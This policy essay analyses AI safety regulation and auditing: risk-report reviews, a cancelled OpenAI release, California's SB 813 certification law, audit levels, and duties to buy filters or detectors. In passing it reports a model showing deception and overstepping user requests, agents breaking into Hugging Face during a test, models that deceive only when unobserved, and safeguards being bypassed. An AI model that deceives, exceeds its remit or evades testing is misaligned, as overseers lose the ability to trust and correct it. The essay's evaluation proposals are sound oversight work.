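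Gyges published the essay in September. A month later, METR called the main argument in Anthropic's report far from adequate, so its ties to the company evidently didn't stop it from criticising Anthropic in public. Those ties could still have softened its judgement in ways nobody can see. One way to check would be to give the same private evidence to a second team with no ties to Anthropic, have each team reach a verdict before reading the other's, and compare the two.

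Access has improved since that review, which relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. That should help METR find problems, but the public will benefit only if METR can also describe them. Anthropic's redactions often prevented this in the November assessment.

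### Did testing stop a release?

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). That would have made a tendency not to check back especially dangerous.

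A company gave up a planned launch after its model failed testing, which is good evidence that developers do not test only for show.

OpenAI seems to have made the decision based on its own standards. Jain said the model fell short of them, and no law in force sets a maximum level of deception. The law might still have influenced the decision, since the EU requires developers to reduce serious risks and California could penalise OpenAI if a release broke its published framework. But neither news report mentions a legal requirement, so the case shows what a company's policy can do but provides little evidence about the effect of the laws.

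OpenAI also had unusual reasons to be careful that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident, according to OpenAI, and later restarted a large training run once new safety and security requirements were in place. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. This check matters because a deceptive model can do damage inside a company even if no customer ever sees it.

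Shelving the model was probably easier for OpenAI than it might have been. The day after the announcement, the company launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said nearly matched GPT-6 Astra and cost less, according to a headline in *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). A company with no substitute ready, or one about to run out of money, would find the same decision much harder.

One cancelled release also can't show how many unsafe models pass. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because testers could see its deception, and a model that deceived people only when it was sure nobody was testing it might have passed. To estimate how often that happens, researchers could train models to have hidden faults and see how many of those models the developer's usual tests catch. The testers shouldn't know which models have the faults, or how many there are.

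### Wasted effort, false reassurance and diverted work

Safety documents can be useless. In April 2025 Google published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks after releasing the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the document "meager" and "worrisome". Google may have done far more testing than it described, but a document that arrives weeks late can't help customers decide whether to start using the model. The EU's duties for frontier models hadn't begun yet, so the law didn't cause this. California now requires large developers to publish a summary when they release a model. That should fix the timing, but a developer could still publish little of substance.

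There is some evidence for the false reassurance argument, but only for its first half, that developers overstate the evidence for safety. METR has twice found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support the case it was making, and the public version of one report left out an important doubt. METR did not study how officials or customers reacted, so its reviews can't show that a report led anyone to allow a more dangerous use of a model. METR also agreed each time that the risk was low, so the reports' conclusions may still have been right even though they exaggerated the strength of the evidence.

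Researchers could fairly easily test how people react to a developer's risk report. They could randomly give a few hundred officials and company buyers the report alone, the report with METR's review attached, or neither, then ask how safe they thought the model was and which uses they would allow. If people who read only the report were much more willing to use the model than those who read nothing, and attaching the review reduced that willingness, reports like this would be giving false reassurance.

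There is less evidence that rules divert effort from better safety work. The forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues that regulations will almost certainly aim at the wrong things and so reduce effective safety work. It supports this with invented stories, which it describes as archetypes more than predictions.

Writing a risk report takes time that staff could have spent on research. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages. But Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident while preparing material for an outside reviewer, so some of this paperwork is also safety work. To measure whether a law diverts safety staff from other work, a developer would need to record how they divided their time before and after the law took effect, and what they stopped doing.

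The timing of the required reports is a more concrete reason for concern. METR (2026) says in a progress report that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looks "much more promising" for misalignment risk than assessing a single model at its public release. A model may already be helping to build its successor by the time it is released. California makes large developers publish their risk summaries at release, which could lead them to time their most careful work for that date. It also requires confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally, but outsiders can't read those to check whether the developer was as careful.

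## Could certificates and duties on users create a market for unproven AI safeguards?

AI safety rules could create a market for unproven safeguards in two ways. A law could protect certified companies from lawsuits before anyone knows how to test for the risks the certificate covers. Or it could give schools, clinics and small companies duties over AI they can't evaluate, so that they buy a filter or a dashboard to show they have complied. California has dropped the riskiest part of its certificate bill, and most of the duties on users haven't taken effect, so much of this is a forecast.

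### A certificate as a legal shield

An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI products. If a certified product injured someone, the certificate would have defeated any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't have held the company or the developer liable. The committee also pointed out that companies using certified AI would have had a reason not to look for faults, because what they found could be used to show intent.

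The shield could also have made safety work unprofitable. Suppose a chatbot company expects to pay $2 million a year in damages, and $600,000 of extra safety work would halve the injuries. Without a certificate, the work saves $1 million, more than it costs. A certificate that blocked every claim would reduce that saving to zero, and one that blocked half the claims would reduce it to $500,000, which is still less than the work costs. A strict verifier could solve this by making the work a condition of the certificate, but only if it could tell whether the work had made the product safer.

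Supporters had good reasons to want private verifiers. A group of academics and civil-society experts told the committee that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, while independent experts could keep standards up to date. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, which sponsored the bill, describes a system in which government sets the safety outcomes, licensed verifiers compete to check them, and companies volunteer for verification in return for a trusted signal and legal clarity.

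Competition would help if verifiers won clients by finding faults more cheaply or accurately. But a company that wants a certificate mainly for legal protection would prefer the verifier most likely to pass it. The committee warned of a "race to the bottom". Fathom told legislators that probably only a handful of organisations could qualify as verifiers, and that it was one of them. ZeroEyes was in a similar position when it promoted grant criteria that few other companies could meet.

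The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies, argued that the shield was unnecessary because a company that met a standard could already use that in its defence, and a court could decide whether the standard was any good.

### What California enacted

The final law is much closer to the lawyers' position. Legislators first weakened the shield to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut, and later removed that too. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill became law on September 9, 2026. An audit that follows an approved standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

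No company has to hire a verifier. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for approving verifiers. The agency must also state on its website that publishing the criteria doesn't mean the state endorses any AI product, though a company's advertising may give the impression that it does.

The law could still produce weak certificates because it lets verifiers take payment from the companies they assess. The payment can't depend on the result, but the hope of repeat business could make verifiers lenient.

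Legislators also narrowed the definition of an audit. In an earlier draft, an audit covered whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final text, it covers the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, which is closer to a SOC 2 report than to a test of the product. Approved verifiers may do more, since the agency has to consider whether they can assess an AI system's risks.

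Because SB 813 creates no duty to buy anything, purchases under it would belong in grade five at most. The early version would have been closer to grade two, with few eligible sellers and legal protection instead of grant money. Courts could move the bill back toward grade two if they came to treat AI audits as evidence of compliance, as Edelman argued judges gradually did with employers' equal-opportunity offices.

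Other states are considering the idea. Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of whether to license verifiers.

### What a rigorous audit would involve

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed that outsiders check developers' safety claims using information the public can't see. They set out four levels of assurance, so that a reader can tell how much an audit proves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

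| Level | What auditors do | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for weeks or a few months, mostly trusting what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Spend months examining systems, internal records and decisions, and interview staff | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
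| 3 | Watch the whole company for years with full access | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion |
| 4 | Verify continuously, using several teams and checks designed to catch cheating | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommended level-one audits for all frontier AI and level-two audits as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the first level-one audits. In January 2026, they considered level three very difficult and level four infeasible.

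An audit can be right about a product and still mislead people about the company. For example, auditors might find that a public chatbot is well controlled without seeing a more powerful model that staff use internally. The company might also change the chatbot's filters a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, and they want certificates to lapse or drop a level when something important changes.

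Auditors would need access to the company's staff, records of how it used its computers, and versions of the model without its safeguards. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it. This would give auditors more leverage than evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill for their next assignment.

The proposal's independence rules are stricter than California's. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in the company, and audit firms couldn't rely heavily on one client or mix audits with consulting. Brundage and colleagues say that banning fees that depend on an audit's result is not enough, and at level three somebody other than the audited company would have to pay. Insurers are one possibility, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Anthropic suggested government money or a pooled fund in its June 2026 policy proposal. There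 is little evidence on which arrangement works best, and Brundage and colleagues don't choose one.

They also want a public body to inspect the auditors and withdraw their credentials if necessary, as the United States has done for auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal. They warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. The early version of SB 813 risked this outcome.

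Some of the co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI and could gain from a bigger audit market. But their paper openly discusses what audits can't detect, which someone selling audits would probably play down. It also cites cases in which British and American government testers found problems that developers fixed before release. These cases are evidence that outside testing can help, but not that private auditors paid by developers would do as well.

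Audits are expensive for smaller companies. A level-two audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue about 0.2% of that revenue. Even a level-one audit would cost a start-up with $2 million in revenue 15% to 30% of it. If customers or courts began to expect a certificate from such companies, many would look for a much cheaper one.

### Can a law require audits before standards exist?

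Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 as enacted by early August. The bill passed by the legislature, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. Developers must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs and publish a summary of the findings.

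This is a grade-one duty, because the law names the product a developer has to buy. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. Four industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the AI auditing market "virtually non-existent" while opposing a related California bill. They had an interest in saying so, but the auditing proposal's estimate of a few hundred full-time specialists also suggests that the field is small.

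Unlike most schools, these developers can afford a good auditor, but they may not choose one. The law helps by requiring the lead auditor to sign the results and disclose conflicts of interest. But the audit mainly shows whether a developer has followed its own framework and the law's other rules, and a developer could fully comply with a weak framework.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would address that weakness. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, government-licensed verifiers would assess whether a very large developer's framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on July 23. An earlier draft included a liability shield for the verifiers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A shield could encourage verifiers to take on the riskiest companies, but it would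 also remove one penalty for careless work.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said the FRONTIER Act could create a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" (Fathom's statement on the bill). That could work for common harms, such as chatbots giving children dangerous advice, because a regulator could compare injury rates among products that different verifiers had passed. It would work badly for catastrophes, because a lenient verifier could go ten years without one and have as good a record as a strict verifier. To judge verifiers sooner, a regulator could give them models with planted faults and count how many they find.

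### Duties on organisations that use AI

Colorado repealed its AI Act before it took effect. The 2024 law would have required organisations that used AI in important decisions, such as hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, have a risk-management programme and complete yearly impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the old law's start date.

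The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps duties to tell people about automated decisions and retain records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It also provides for human review of some decisions. Enforcement may start later, because as of June a court order had suspended it until 14 days after a ruling on the AI company xAI's request to block the law, LawFuel reported.

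These changes probably make unverified purchases less likely. A rejected job applicant either receives a notice or doesn't, so an employer can easily check whether its notification software works. An impact assessment is much harder to judge, and software could fill one with plausible text. The old law would have created yearly demand for these assessments.

Some employers had already begun to prepare, and Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* advised them to redirect their planning to the new law. Any that had bought assessment software for the June deadline had paid to meet a duty that never took effect. Proskauer doesn't say how many had done so or what they bought.

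The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties on organisations that use "high-risk" AI, for example to select job applicants or grade students. These organisations will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs. Public bodies and some companies will also have to assess its effects on people's rights. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new starting dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into other products. One reason for the delay was to give companies time to get the necessary standards before the duties begin.

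Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that can generate certain kinds of prohibited material unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate technical measures to "reliably prevent" it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that providers must consider foreseeable misuse, while organisations that only use a system break the ban only if they use it to make such material. A small developer now has a strong reason to buy a filter, but can't tell from the word "adequate" how good the filter has to be.

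Rules on labelling AI-generated content apply mostly to the companies that make the generators. Since August 2, 2026, California has required them to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The EU similarly requires machine-readable marks, and people who publish deepfakes there must generally disclose that the content is artificial.

### What would a school, clinic or small developer buy?

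A school might buy a *content detector*, which estimates whether AI wrote an essay or made a picture. It wouldn't need one to comply with the labelling rules, since a teacher who makes a deepfake for a history lesson already knows it is fake. A school that bought a detector to comply would have misread its duty, which would put the purchase in grade three. A purchase made to catch cheating would be in grade five.

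Older detectors performed poorly. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its detector recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and it withdrew the tool that July. If AI had written 200 of a school's 1,000 essays, a detector like that would have flagged 52 of them and wrongly flagged 72 of the other 800. In the same year, Stanford researchers tested seven detectors, which on average wrongly flagged more than 60% of essays by non-native English speakers. Today's detectors may be much better, but they also have to recognise writing from better models. To know how well a detector works, a school would need a recent test on pupils like its own.

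A small developer would be more likely to buy a filter, which blocks forbidden requests or outputs. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the strongest had become much harder to defeat. Those were mostly large developers' own safeguards, so the findings don't show how well a filter sold to a start-up would work. But they show why a vendor's score on ordinary requests isn't enough. The EU's duty covers foreseeable misuse, so some testers have to try to get past the filter.

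A clinic might buy a monitoring dashboard to show that it oversees an AI system that ranks emergency patients. The dashboard could record every warning even if nobody read them. An inspector could check by picking five old warnings and asking what staff did about each. The clinic might also buy compliance software that drafts its policies and assessments, but finished documents don't show that anyone has done the work they describe, as the allegations against Delve illustrate.

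The EU's filter and monitoring duties leave the method open, so purchases made to meet them would belong in grade three or four. This is still a forecast, because the filter duty is days old and the monitoring duties are a year away, so there has been little time for purchases that can be traced to them. It could be wrong, since many AI products already come with filters and logs, and a school or clinic may decide that these are enough. It would then avoid an extra purchase but still rely on the seller's word that the safeguards work.

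### Design choices that would reduce the risks

| Risk | Design choice |
|---|---|
| Verifiers compete to be lenient | A public body assigns them, pays them from a common fund and repeats some of their audits |
| A certificate blocks lawsuits before the tests are reliable | Courts treat it as evidence only, as in California |
| The product changes after certification | The certificate names the version tested and lapses after an important change |
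| Audits become compulsory before there are enough auditors | Duties start with the largest developers and expand as more auditors qualify |
| Small developers can't tell whether a filter is adequate | A public laboratory tests filters against determined users and publishes the results |
| Users buy dashboards and documents for inspectors to see | Inspectors check what staff did about a sample of real warnings |
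| Companies use contracts to escape responsibility | The law cancels such clauses |

Colorado has already adopted the last of these for discrimination. The state's new law voids contract terms that shield an AI's developer or user from liability for its own violations, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. An employer therefore can't use a software contract to avoid responsibility for its own violations, and a large vendor can't use its standard terms to make a small employer pay for the vendor's mistakes.

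The public laboratory would probably help small buyers most. It would have to keep some of its tests secret and change them often, or vendors would build filters that work on little besides the tests. It should also publish how often each filter blocks harmless requests. Otherwise a vendor could get a perfect safety score by blocking nearly everything, and a clinic might learn only after buying the filter that it blocks ordinary questions about anatomy.
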